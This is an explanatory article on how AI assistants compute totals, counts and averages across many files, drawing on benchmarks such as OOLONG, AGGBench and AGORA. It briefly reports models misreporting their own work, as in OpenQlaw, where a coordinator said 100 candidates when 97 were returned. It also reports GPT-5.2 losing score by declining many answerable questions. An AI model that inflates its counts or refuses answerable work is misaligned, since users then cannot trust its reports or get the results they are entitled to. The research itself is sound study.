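# How an AI assistant should answer when asked for totals, counts or averages across many files

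## What an aggregation question asks for and how an assistant can respond

An aggregation question asks for something that must be calculated from many records, such as a count, sum, average, maximum or ranking. People put such questions to AI assistants like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude by attaching files and asking in ordinary words. Suppose a user at a small company attaches 240 supplier invoices as PDFs and asks what the company spent in 2025, expecting one number. Most of the invoices are in euros and some are in dollars. A few are scans. One supplier sent the same invoice twice, another issued a credit note, and several documents are dated December 2024 or January 2026.

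No single invoice contains that number. If the user had asked what the printing firm charged in March, the assistant would need only one document and could ignore the other 239 once it found the right one. For the yearly total, it has to find every invoice that belongs to 2025, take the right figure from each (the amount due, for example, not a balance carried over from last month), convert the dollar amounts, subtract the credit note and add up the rest. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) divide the work into similar steps in *OOLONG*, a benchmark of counting and comparison questions over long texts. The steps are to identify the relevant pieces, classify each one and combine the results. They chose pieces that are easy to judge one at a time, so that the difficulty lies in handling all of them together.

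Small error rates add up quickly across many files. If an assistant reads each invoice correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all 240 readings are right is 0.99 to the power 240, or about 9%. At 99.9% per invoice, it is about 79%. Some mistakes will be harmless, since a slip of €12 hardly changes a yearly total, but a misplaced decimal point on the largest invoice could outweigh all the other invoices combined. With a maximum or minimum, one missing record either changes nothing or makes the answer wrong. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of searching a stack of CVs for the youngest candidate, and a single unread CV may be that candidate's.

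Usage studies give only a rough idea of how often people ask aggregation questions, because they count data analysis as a whole. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts that people sent to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant for office work, during one week in February 2026. Data analysis, including Excel work, made up 1.5% of them, but the sample excludes Copilot use inside Excel itself. Counting people instead of prompts makes data analysis look more common. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of the company version of ChatGPT, found that large shares of weekly users do data analysis or financial and tax tasks. OpenAI reported in 2026 that a tenth of finance staff's ChatGPT messages concern analysis and calculation.

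### The question in symbols

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, describe the contrast as "find all" against "find one", and give it a formal definition. A question q names a type of thing and sets conditions on it. In the invoice case the type is "supplier invoice" and the condition is a date in 2025. Write C for the whole collection of files. The answer set Ans(q, C) then contains every thing of the right type for which the text of C shows that all the conditions hold. Since C is often too long to process in one go, a system cuts it into parts c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, finds the answer set of each part, and takes the union:

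Ans(q, C) = Ans(q, c₁) ∪ Ans(q, c₂) ∪ … ∪ Ans(q, cₙ)

A union merges duplicates, so an invoice that turns up in two parts counts once. The answer to "how many?" is the size of the set. A sum needs one more step. Let v(e) be the amount on invoice e, in euros, with a minus sign for a credit note. Then:

Total = Σ v(e), over all e in Ans(q, C)

A system has to merge duplicate invoices before it adds up the amounts, and it has to identify them by something like supplier and invoice number. If it merged equal amounts instead, it would keep only one of the twelve records from a hosting company that bills €49 every month. The invoice that arrived twice should count once, because its two files represent the same record.

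It also matters where the text is split. If one part ends after the first page of an invoice, the date may be in one part and the amount in the next, so neither part alone shows a complete 2025 invoice. Zhu and colleagues built a system that allows for this by matching evidence about the same thing from different parts before it decides. With invoices, the easy remedy is to split only between files.

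A system also cannot always combine finished results from separate batches. Sums add up correctly as long as no invoice is in two batches, and the largest of the batch maximums is the overall maximum. But averaging the batch averages can give the wrong answer. If 80 invoices average €500 and another 20 average €2,000, the average of the two averages is €1,250, while the true average over the 100 invoices is €800. The system has to keep each batch's sum and count, then divide the total sum by the total count. Adding up the number of different suppliers in each batch can also give the wrong total, because the same supplier can appear in every batch.

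The definition also treats the collection as the only evidence. Read strictly, this means the assistant can only total the 2025 invoices among these 240 files, and that total equals what the company spent only if the user attached every 2025 invoice. Converting a dollar invoice to euros also requires an exchange rate, which may not be in the files.

### How the files reach the model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the number of tokens it can work with at one time, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory". Context windows have grown, and Claude Fable 5.2 has one of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* The same article says that 200,000 tokens hold about 500 pages, while OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in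 ChatGPT Enterprise* equates 128,000 tokens with roughly 200 pages. If the 240 invoices run to two pages each, they come to between 190,000 and 310,000 tokens by these estimates, well within a million-token window. There can also be a separate limit on pages. When Anthropic opened the million-token window to all developers for two earlier models in March 2026, its *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* set the limit at 600 images or PDF pages per request, which would still allow the 480 pages of invoices.

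The model reads directly when it answers from text in its context window without running a program. How much of the files it reads depends on what the product around the model puts in the window, not only on the window's size. According to a mid-2026 version of OpenAI's guide, ChatGPT Enterprise puts up to 110,000 tokens from text documents into the window. If several documents together exceed that limit, the product divides 55,000 tokens evenly among them, then divides another 55,000 in proportion to what is left of each. For 240 invoices of equal length, that is about 460 tokens each, or between a third and three-fifths of a two-page invoice by the estimates above, so the included text may omit the amount due, which is usually near the end.

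The rest of the text goes into a search index. A retrieval system searches the collection for passages that match the question and gives the model only those that rank highest. This works very well for the question about the printing firm's March invoice but badly for a yearly total, because the sum leaves out every invoice that ranks too low.

With code execution, the model writes a program or a database query, a computer runs it, and the model reports the result. The program can open all 240 files, whatever the size of the context window. Whether an assistant runs code may depend on the file format alone. According to the same guide, ChatGPT Enterprise analyzes spreadsheets with Python code by default but treats PDFs as text to read and search. In Claude, according to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, users have to turn on code execution before they can upload an Excel workbook. A program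 can also use only the data it can access. OpenAI notes that the Python environment ChatGPT uses for data analysis cannot make web requests, so the user has to supply the exchange rates for the dollar invoices or connect a source that has them.

OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* gives a limit of 80 files every three hours, so uploading all the invoices would take more than six hours. On the free plan, which allows three files a day, it would take 80 days. It is more practical to upload them in a ZIP archive, which ChatGPT may be able to open with its data analysis tools. The same page lists counting spreadsheet rows with a particular attribute as something people can ask for.

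A spreadsheet of that sort is usually already close to structured data, meaning a table in which every row is one record and every column holds one kind of value in one format. The PDFs are raw files, and a person or program has to turn them into such a table before a query can run. In Koshorek and colleagues' method, a model first proposes the columns from a handful of sample documents and questions, then fills in one row per document. The column descriptions have to be strict about format, since one million may appear as 1,000,000, as 1M, or as 1 in a document that counts in millions. For the invoices, the columns might be supplier, invoice number, date, currency, amount and amount in euros. Once the table exists, the user's question becomes a line of SQL, the standard language for querying databases: SELECT SUM(amount_eur) FROM invoices WHERE year = 2025. The computer will do that addition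 correctly, but the total will still be wrong if a row is missing or holds a wrong amount.

### The responses open to an assistant

Faced with the 240 invoices, an assistant can do any of the following.

- Answer from reading. The model goes through the text in its context window and states a total.
- Use a tool. The model writes a program or query that extracts and adds the amounts, and reports what comes back.
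- Answer in part. The assistant gives a total for the invoices it could process and names the ones it could not, or gives an estimate from a sample.
- Ask what is meant. "Spent" could refer to invoices received or to payments made, with or without value-added tax.
- Decline. The assistant explains that it cannot produce a reliable total, and why. Declining all or part of an answer in this way is called abstention.

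With any of these, it can also show its work, for instance by listing the files and amounts behind the total, and state how uncertain the result is.

Some products use fixed rules to make part of this choice. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an assistant at a Japanese university hospital that puts either the full text of an attachment into the context window or none of it. If the text does not fit, the model works on the file in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can run programs, or has a second model read it. The developers decided against retrieving excerpts because they did not want the model to answer as if it had read a whole document when it had read only part. Scans go to the model as images, and its instructions for forms forbid filling in unclear numbers or dates with plausible values. That rule would also suit scanned invoices,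 because a reader can't tell from a total whether any of the amounts in it were guessed.

An estimate from a sample is a partial answer, and the mathematics is well understood for sums, counts and averages. The simplest method in *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) is to draw records at random, process them carefully, scale up the result and attach a confidence interval. Suppose 60 of the 240 invoices, drawn at random, average €1,000 with a standard deviation of €800. The estimated total is then €240,000, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus about €42,000. That might do for a rough budget but not for a tax return, and there is little reason to sample 240 files that a program can open in minutes. Sampling is more useful for collections where carefully processing every record would take too much time or money.

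Asking what the user means matters more than it might seem, because real questions tend to be underspecified, as Bertsch and colleagues note from studies of how people write to language models. An unstated choice can change the result greatly. Zhu and colleagues sort the ambiguities that distort counts and give invented examples with two readings each. "How many stores opened near HQ recently?" comes to 8 stores if it means within five kilometres and the past six months, and to 47 if it means within twenty kilometres and the past three years. The number of experiments that mention a dataset is 52 if each paper counts once and 136 if each section does. A count of chemical compounds depends on the rule for deciding when two names refer to the same substance. The invoice question is ambiguous in the same three ways: which date puts an invoice in 2025, whether a credit note is a separate document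 or a correction to another, and what makes two files the same invoice.

A good reply to the invoice question will probably combine several of these responses. The assistant might run a program over all 240 files, give the total for the 236 it could read, name the four illegible scans, and ask whether the figure should include value-added tax. It doesn't always need to wait for an answer before calculating. If the table has both amounts, giving the total with and without tax takes almost no extra work, and the user can pick. Zhu and colleagues put the clarifying question at the very start of their system, but they were dealing with a large body of text, where every passage takes effort to search and judge, and a misunderstanding discovered at the end means repeating the whole search.

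## Judging whether the files can simply be read

Reading the files is the quickest of these responses, and it works well for many questions. The 240 invoices fit in a million-token context window, so the model can refer to any of them. To get the total right, though, it has to find every relevant amount, use each one exactly once and keep a running sum. Models are much worse at this than at looking up a single fact.

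Having to check everything is hard for models even when they don't have to add anything up. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models lists of random letter strings, about 128,000 tokens long, and asked for a run of neighbouring strings that met certain conditions. Every list contained exactly one such run, so the right answer was the same whether they asked for any matching run or all of them. Most of the models were much less accurate when asked for all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception and improved.

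Counting is harder still, partly because of how models do it. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered between 1 and 20 short records through ordinary text and asked open-weight models how many there were. Models that had to answer at once drew on all the records together and estimated the number only roughly. Even in passages of 1,000 tokens, their median accuracy fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and zero for twenty. Models that could write out their reasoning first went through the records one at a time, updating an internal count. This raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, but accuracy still fell when many records lay in a long text.

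### How small errors add up

The earlier calculation for the 240 invoices works for any number of records. If a model handles each record correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all N right with probability pᴺ. For 200 records, that is about 13% when p is 0.99 and 82% when p is 0.999. To have a 95% chance of getting all 200 right, the model's error rate must be no higher than about one in 3,900 records.

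Shan and colleagues use the same formula to explain why models that reason step by step still miscount. They write γ_L for the chance of failing on one record in a text of length L. The chance of counting N records correctly is then about (1 − γ_L)ᴺ, or roughly 1 − Nγ_L when Nγ_L is small. With five records to find, the reasoning version of Ministral 3-8B, a small open-weight model, counted correctly 97% of the time in passages of 1,000 tokens and 70% of the time in passages of 20,000. By the formula, its failure rate per record rose from about 0.7% to about 7%. Adding files therefore gives the model more records to handle and makes it more likely to fail on each one.

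In practice, mistakes are often not independent. A model that misreads one supplier's date format will probably misread it on all of that supplier's invoices. This makes a perfect result more likely than the formula gives, but a failure affects many records at once.

A few wrong records don't always spoil the answer, because some errors cancel. Suppose a model misreads each of 200 amounts by €10, too high or too low at random. The total will typically be off by about €10 × √200, or €141. If every misreading goes the same way, the total will be off by €2,000. Skipped invoices don't cancel each other out, because each one lowers the total (unless it is a credit note). Invoices added twice don't either, because each one raises it. Errors also can't cancel in a maximum, which comes from a single record.

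Whether mistakes cancel out in a count depends on how common the category is. Suppose 40 of 200 invoices are for travel, and the model misclassifies 5% of the travel invoices and 5% of the others. On average it misses 2 of the 40 and wrongly includes 8 of the other 160, so it reports 46. If 100 of the invoices were for travel, it would miss 5 and wrongly include 5, and the count would be right on average. Counts of rare categories therefore tend to be too high even when the error rate is the same for files inside and outside the category.

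We have little evidence on which way models err. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) reports that a model counting events in logs of an AI agent's actions mostly overcounted, even when it could see the whole log. Errors can also be large without giving the user any reason for suspicion. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a row. Each model whose limit they could determine was nearly always right up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. Beyond that length, many wrong answers were round numbers, and some were off by exactly 100. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors past its limit.

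### What OOLONG measured

OOLONG, the benchmark used in the invoice example, offers the most detailed evidence on direct reading. To build OOLONG-synth, one of its two parts, Bertsch and colleagues took ten collections of short texts labelled by category, including text messages (spam or not), film reviews (positive or negative) and news headlines (by topic). They gave each text a date and a user ID, then joined many texts into inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. They asked questions about the whole input, such as how many messages are spam, which user has the most negative reviews, or in which month one topic first overtook another. The model has to work out each text's category itself. Going by average lengths, a 128,000-token input holds roughly 2,100 text messages or 320 film reviews.

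OOLONG-real uses messier data: transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which players improvise a story in Dungeons & Dragons. An episode averages 55,000 tokens, and the questions cover between one and 24 episodes. A model might have to count a character's dice rolls or name the spell that the players cast most often. The answer key comes from figures that fans of the show had already compiled by hand. The players often mention several numbers while settling a single roll, and sometimes they take a roll back, so the model has to decide what counts as one event, much as someone counting complaints in meeting notes would.

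Both parts give partial credit for near misses. If the true number is y and the model answers ŷ, the score is

score = 0.75^|y − ŷ|

A numerical answer that is off by one earns 0.75, off by three 0.42, and off by ten 0.06. Categories, users and dates have to match exactly. Because of the partial credit, a score of 60 may well mean that fewer than 60% of the answers were exactly right. The same percentage error also earns less on larger counts. An error of 2% earns 0.75 on a count of 50 but almost nothing on a count of 1,000. This may explain part of the drop in scores on longer texts, where counts are larger, but it doesn't affect the many questions whose answers aren't numbers.

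These are the OOLONG-synth scores of six models, all released in 2025, by length of text in tokens:

| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.1 | 77.7 | 64.6 | 50.1 | 40.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 69.8 | 56.8 | 36.6 | 25.1 |
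| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |

Of the 15 models with a score at 128,000 tokens, 14 scored below 50. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5 largely because it declined so many questions. Scores on the transcripts fell too. GPT-5 dropped from 58.7 with one episode to 36.5 with three, and Gemini 3 Pro from 64.7 to 54.1. In OOLONG-synth, every model did worst on questions about time, which matters when a user wants the total for a particular year.

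The 240 invoices don't match either part exactly. They are about as long as the longest texts many of these models can take, but they contain far fewer records than an OOLONG-synth text of that length. By number of records alone, they are closer to the table's left columns, where even the best model lost about a tenth of the available credit.

The models' main difficulty was picking out the relevant texts and adding them up, rather than labelling them. Labelling mistakes can accumulate, since a model that misjudges one message in 50 will be far out after 2,000, so Bertsch and colleagues tested whether they explained the falling scores. They wrote the correct category next to every text, so that four models only had to find the relevant texts and count the labels. Scores rose by between 0.79 and 10.9 points. The gain was no larger on long texts than on short ones, and GPT-5 nano, the smallest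 model in its family, did not gain more than GPT-5. These results apply to texts that are easy to classify, because the researchers chose simple tasks and removed the few examples that two other models both got wrong. Labelling could well cause more errors with faded scans or ambiguous contracts.

A system for analyzing microscope images also found items but miscounted them. In *OpenQlaw* (2026), a model called QuPAINT lists the thin flakes of material it finds in an image and often states how many there are. Among responses that stated a number, only 13% gave one that matched the model's own list. In another trial, QuPAINT returned 97 candidates, but the language model coordinating the work reported 100.

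A reasoning model writes intermediate text before it replies, up to a fixed limit, and going through every record can use up that limit before the model reaches an answer. For example, notes of 30 tokens on each of 2,100 messages would take 63,000 tokens. With OOLONG-synth texts of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing on 45% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 64%, even though the texts took up only a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's window. At 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro reached the limit on only 11.8%, and Bertsch and colleagues could not say why. DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56.3% of the reasoning traces they sampled. It usually labeled every text before deciding which ones the question was about.

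Letting a model reason for longer doesn't necessarily help. A higher reasoning setting helped GPT-5 nano on short texts but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. For texts of the same length, Gemini 3 Pro's longer reasoning traces were less likely to end in a correct answer, though that may be because harder questions take more thought. A blank reply is easy to notice and does less harm than a wrong total stated confidently.

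### Scores of newer models

More recent models read better, but they still do worse on longer inputs. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on 50 OOLONG-synth questions at 128,000 tokens in September 2026, and it scored 64% by reading. GPT-5 had scored 46.4 at that length, on a larger set of questions. With only 50 questions, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so GPT-5.6-sol may be no better than Gemini 3 Pro was. GPT-5.6-sol scored between 70% and 86% when it could use tools. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that GPT-5 also does better as a coding agent than as a reader.

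Pham and colleagues also tested the "find all" step by itself. They gave models about 120,000 tokens of documents describing 160 people and asked who met a set of three to five conditions. Only five did, and many others met all the conditions but one. GPT-5.6-sol named exactly those five in 58% of cases. If a user had asked for a sum over those five people, any wrong name could have changed it.

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, October 2026) gives scores for GPT-5.4 at several input lengths. On OOLONG-synth, the model's score fell from 71.8% at 10,000 tokens to 60.0% at 40,000 and 47.9% at 320,000, where guessing would earn about 16%. Each length had only 30 questions, so the individual figures are rough. On RULER, an older benchmark made up mostly of finding planted facts, the same model scored between 93% and 95% at every length. A high score for finding facts in long documents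 is therefore very weak evidence of whether a model can total them.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 shows a milder decline on GraphWalks, a related task in which a model traces connections through a long list of links. The task requires careful reading across the whole text, but it doesn't involve computing a total. According to Agentpedia, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million in June 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 85.9 and 68.1.

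In Dai and Fan's counting test, Claude Fable 5 was reliable up to 317 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 89. The median limit was 50, and the best model reached 627. From the oldest group of models in the study to the newest, the median context window grew about 80-fold, but the median counting limit grew only 1.6-fold. Reasoning made no difference to the median, unlike in Shan and colleagues' experiment. Dai and Fan argue that this is because notes only help if the model can tie each one to a particular place in the text, which is not possible when the items are identical. Invoices normally have numbers and dates, so a model should do better with them. A column of repeated €49 charges with no other details would be closer to the test.

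Formatting also affected how high a model could count. One model could count up to 89 repetitions of the letter *a* when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs did. A limit measured on one kind of file may not hold for another.

### Where reading breaks down on tables

Models can also become less accurate as spreadsheets grow, even though each value already has a row and a column. *TABLEROUTE* (Wang, Gan and Qi, 2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, on questions about Wikipedia tables. It compared tables of up to 2,048 tokens with tables of more than 6,144, which is still tiny next to a modern context window. Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 68.7% on questions that only required looking up a value, and from 74.7% to 44.9% on aggregation. It fell by 36 points on arithmetic such as differences and ratios, though there were only about 100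 arithmetic questions.

The three models started to decline at different sizes. Wang and colleagues measured the largest table size at which they could still be confident that each model's accuracy was within 10 points of its accuracy on small tables. For lookups and filtering, the limit was 4,608 tokens for GPT-4o mini, 4,352 for Llama 3.3 and 4,096 for Qwen2.5, each counted with the model's own tokenizer. The limits were lower for sorting, aggregation and arithmetic. The researchers use these limits to decide when a system should switch from reading to another method. Today's models can surely handle larger tables, so the figures are out of date, but the approach would work for any model. Testing a model on the relevant kind of question at increasing table sizes would show where its scores drop and it should no longer be trusted.

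They also went through 200 wrong answers at each of three table sizes and recorded the first thing that went wrong:

| First error | Short (under 4,000 tokens) | Long (fits in the window) | Too big for the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong column, value or condition | 44% | 31% | 52% |
| Wrong calculation | 24% | 28% | – |
| Missed rows or cells | 17% | 26% | – |
| Faulty table reduction or program | 7% | 11% | 41% |
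| Other | 8% | 4% | 7% |

The shares are a rough guide because the wrong answers came from a mix of methods, not only from direct reading. A program has to process tables that don't fit in the window, and missed rows and wrong sums then count as program errors. Missed rows become more common as tables grow, which agrees with the OOLONG results. But the most common error at every size was misunderstanding the table or the question, such as taking figures from the wrong column. In the invoice example, the assistant might add up the amounts before tax when the user wanted them after tax. This kind of mistake would hardly show up in OOLONG, because its texts have simple categories and its questions state which one to count.

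### Signs that reading is safe

An assistant can check most of the following before it starts, and the more of them apply, the safer it is to read.

- One record, or very few, contains the answer. The printing firm's March invoice is a question of this kind, and GPT-5.4's steady scores on RULER suggest that length is then a minor problem.
- There are no more than about 15 or 20 records. *The Position Curse* (2026) found that Qwen3.5 models with at least 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, counted lists of up to 20 items correctly at least 94% of the time. In *OpenQlaw*, accuracy dropped sharply beyond about 15 observations. A strong model that reasons first can probably manage several dozen, but someone should test that on similar files before relying on it.
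- The text is short, at most a few thousand tokens, and all of it is in the context window. If the product has cut each document down to fit, as ChatGPT Enterprise may do with a large batch, the model can't make up for what is missing.
- Each record has its own number, name or date, so that the model can keep its place, and it is obvious which figure to take from it.
- A small error would not change the answer. If a company spent five times as much on rent as on travel, a model that misses a few receipts will still say correctly which was larger. An exact total leaves no such room, and neither does a ranking in which two suppliers are nearly level.
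- The model has room to write down every record and its value before it gives the total. With twelve invoices, this takes a few lines, and the user can check the sum on a calculator.

The yearly total for the 240 invoices is certain to meet only one of these conditions, because most of the invoices have their own number. If a user attached only the twelve invoices from the hosting company and asked for their total, the assistant could reasonably get the answer by reading them, as long as it listed the amounts.

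## Making sure every relevant file is counted

The yearly total depends on all 240 invoices, but some may never reach the calculation. Coverage is the share of relevant records that reach it. When files don't fit in the context window, many products use retrieval instead, which leaves out every file that ranks too low.

A typical retrieval system cuts the files into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, ranks the passages by their similarity to it, and gives the model the top k, where k is a number the developer chose in advance. Koshorek and colleagues set k to 40, with up to 500 tokens per passage. A system with these settings could retrieve passages from at most 40 of the 240 invoices. A two-page invoice takes up two or three passages, so the system could retrieve only 13 to 20 such invoices in full.

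Retrieving more results (a higher k) helps less than one might expect because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, it brings in a lot of irrelevant text and soon fills the context window. Similarity search also handles conditions such as "before 2020" or "over 200 kg" poorly. For a question about 2025, an invoice dated 3 January 2026 will rank about as high as one dated 3 January 2025.

The model also can't easily tell when to stop searching. For a yearly total, nothing in the first 40 invoices shows whether there are 41 or 400. Letting the model search again doesn't solve this. Koshorek and colleagues tested an OpenAI service that could search repeatedly, and on one collection it did worse than a single search, which they attribute to the model's inability to tell when it has found everything. A program that works through a list of files avoids this problem because it stops at the end of the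 list.

### What missing files do to averages and sums

In one of their tests, Koshorek and colleagues used 22 Wikipedia pages, one for each football World Cup from 1930 to 2022, and asked for the average number of goals per tournament. The passages that the retrieval system found covered only 13 tournaments. Another system filled the context window with as many pages as would fit, which was eight. Both divided correctly by the number of tournaments they had:

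| Tournaments included | Goals | Average | Error in average | Error in sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 2,720 | 123.64 | – | – |
| 13 | 1,739 | 133.8 | 8% too high | 36% too low |
| 8 | 954 | 119.25 | 4% too low | 65% too low |

The question was only about the average, but the sums show what would have happened if a user had asked for all the goals ever scored. (The true sum is 22 × 123.64.) An average can survive missing files because the system divides a smaller sum by a smaller number. Its error depends on how much the missing records differ from the rest:

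error in average = share missing × (average of included records − average of missing records)

The retrieval system missed nine of the 22 tournaments. Those nine had 981 goals, or 109 each, while the 13 it found averaged 133.8. Its average was therefore too high by 9/22 × (133.8 − 109), or about 10 goals, and its total was too low by 981. The other system found only eight tournaments but came closer to the true average, because the 14 it left out happened to be fairly typical, at about 126 goals each. Missing files affect a count as much as a sum, since 13 tournaments instead of 22 is 41% too few.

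An average that leaves out some files is accurate only if the missing files resemble the others, and often they don't. Suppose 200 of the 240 invoices average €400, and the other 40 are scanned €5,000 invoices from the landlord. If the assistant can't read scans, it will report an average of €400 instead of about €1,167, and a total of €80,000 instead of €280,000.

Both World Cup answers included the number of tournaments. Anyone who knew there had been 22 could have seen at once that something was missing.

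### Searching compared with building a table

Koshorek and colleagues also measured how often each system was right on two larger collections. One consisted of 350 invented hotel pages, which no model could have seen in training. The other consisted of companies' financial filings. They compared retrieval and direct reading with their own table-building method. A model judged whether each answer matched the correct one:

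| Method | Hotels | Financial filings |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the top 40 passages | 33.1% | 59.8% |
| OpenAI service with repeated searches | 18.4% | 59.3% |
| Read as much text as fits | 47.3% | 4.0% |
| Build a table, with columns proposed by a model | 51.8% | 23.4% |
| Build a table, with columns defined by the researchers | 89.9% | 72.5% |

The hotel scores are the better guide to aggregation. Questions about the filings usually need only one document, which is why retrieval did reasonably well on them. The World Cup scores mean little, because OpenAI's o3 answered 71% of those questions correctly without seeing any documents.

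The table method did badly on the filings when a model proposed the columns. The model described one column as "The capital expenditure of the company", without giving a unit. Two companies therefore each had a value of 1, which meant a million for one and a billion for the other. Adding them gives 2, when the right answer is 1,001 million. Every filing had its row, so a check for missing files would not have caught the error. Defining good columns with a model's help took the researchers a few hours. That is a lot of work for a single question, but it makes sense for a company that asks for the same totals every month.

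### How little of the evidence retrieval finds

A system can give a wrong answer because it missed files or because it miscounted the ones it had. AGGBench, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, distinguishes these errors by recording which passages each answer depends on. It has 362 counting questions about 45 research papers, such as how many of the papers apply to the legal domain. The correct counts go up to 29. The researchers then added unrelated papers until only 178 of 16,294 passages, or 1.09%, contained evidence for any of the questions.

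With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, ordinary retrieval found 4.2% of the evidence passages in the original papers and 0.8% in the larger collection. The eight more elaborate systems that Zhu and colleagues took from other researchers each found less than 10% in both. Their own system, DFA, found 62.3% in the original papers and 21.1% in the larger collection. It filters passages by keyword but keeps the rejected ones, so it can go back to them if a filter turns out to be too strict. With the newer Gemini 3 Flash, DFA found 49% of the evidence in the larger collection, which would still be far too little for a total.

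These percentages may even be too high. To create the answer key, a model first discarded the passages it classified as irrelevant, and people checked only the rest. Any evidence the model wrongly discarded is probably missing from the key.

Fetching more passages made the counts worse. When Zhu and colleagues raised the number of passages fetched from 5 to 50 on the original papers, ordinary retrieval found 7.2% of the evidence instead of 4.2%, but the average error rose from 46% to 186% of the true count. Nearly all the extra passages were irrelevant, and the model presumably counted things in them that didn't qualify.

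A count can also be close to the truth when a system has found few of the relevant files, so a plausible count isn't evidence that it found the right ones. In the larger collection, ordinary retrieval was off by 2.3 on average and DFA by 3.2, although DFA had found about 26 times as much evidence. More than half of the correct counts were five or lower, so a low guess was often close.

On the question about legal papers, ordinary retrieval missed a passage because its wording was too different from the question's. A system that reasoned and searched in several rounds stopped after finding only some of the papers. Another had organized the collection in advance, but without a legal category. DFA got the count right by searching for words like "legal" and "law" and then loosening or tightening the filter. When DFA did answer wrongly, about 15% of the time the model had used a search tool with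 the wrong settings.

Files with uniform wording are easier to find. Zhu and colleagues also turned 48 databases into text using fixed templates, and most of the systems found over 70% of the evidence in that text. Invoices probably fall in between, since they contain similar information but every supplier has its own layout.

*Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces GlobalQA, a benchmark of more than 13,000 questions about some 2,000 résumés. For 42.6% of the questions, the answer depends on more than 20 résumés, so one search that returns 20 can't be enough. The best existing method scored 1.51 out of 100, and the researchers' own system scored 6.63. Both used small Qwen2.5 models, which are weak by current standards, so a modern assistant should do much better. Still, finding slightly more of the relevant files helps little with a count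 if many are still missing. The researchers' system found more of the right résumés than ordinary retrieval did, yet it scored only 0.01 on counting questions.

### Asking every document the same question

A system can avoid ranking files by asking the same question about each one. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Large-Scale Document Collections*, tested this on MuDABench, a set of 332 questions about more than 80,000 pages of company reports. Each question has its own set of 5 to 38 documents. A simple question might be to calculate the variance of the companies' total costs in 2021, and a harder one to calculate it only for companies that use a Big Four auditor.

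With ordinary retrieval, GPT-4o correctly answered at most 14% of the simple questions and 5% of the complex ones. Li and colleagues designed an alternative in which one model writes the questions to ask of each document, another answers them one document at a time, and a program calculates the result from the answers. The best versions were right on 24% of the simple questions and 16% of the complex ones. Two volunteers who answered some of the questions got 83% and 73%.

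The main remaining problem was extracting the right facts from each document. The document-by-document method obtained fewer than 60% of the facts it needed, even though it went through every relevant file. For example, annual reports often print this year's figures next to last year's, and the model sometimes mixed them up. Extraction was harder in longer documents.

Other mistakes came from looking for the wrong information in each document. One question was which companies had held the largest number of extraordinary shareholder meetings, but the system checked each document only for whether there had been one. Another was which companies had changed auditors between 2021 and 2022. The system looked for a report that mentioned the change, but an annual report usually names only the current auditor, so the system should have found the auditor's name in each year's report and compared the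 two.

Accuracy also fell when Li and colleagues included irrelevant files, such as 2023 reports for a question about 2021 and 2022. Increasing the number of files by half in this way lowered accuracy from 22% to 16% on simple questions and from 16% to 12% on complex ones. The published version of the paper corrects some labelling errors, and newer results may differ.

### Agents that explore the files themselves

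Newer assistants often work as agents that open folders, search files and run programs. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with this kind of access to collections totalling 9,664 real workplace documents. Each of the 362 questions has one numerical answer that depends on several files. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 59.4%, and GPT-5.5 scored 54.7%. On a sample of 40 questions, graduate researchers with a text editor and a search function scored 82.5%, while the best model scored 60%.

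The researchers removed every question that three test models all answered correctly, so these scores are lower than they would be on everyday questions. Two other models scored over 90% on a sample of the removed questions. AGORA also tests whether an agent can find a few scattered files. That is easier in one respect than computing a total across all the files, because the agent can ignore most of the collection.

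Skipping a necessary document was still one of the three most common kinds of error for nearly all the models. The others were taking the wrong value from the right file and ignoring part of the question. More searching rarely fixed a failing attempt. Correct answers mostly came after a small or moderate number of steps, while very long attempts usually ended in a wrong answer. GPT-5.5 ran out of time, steps or context window on about a quarter of the questions.

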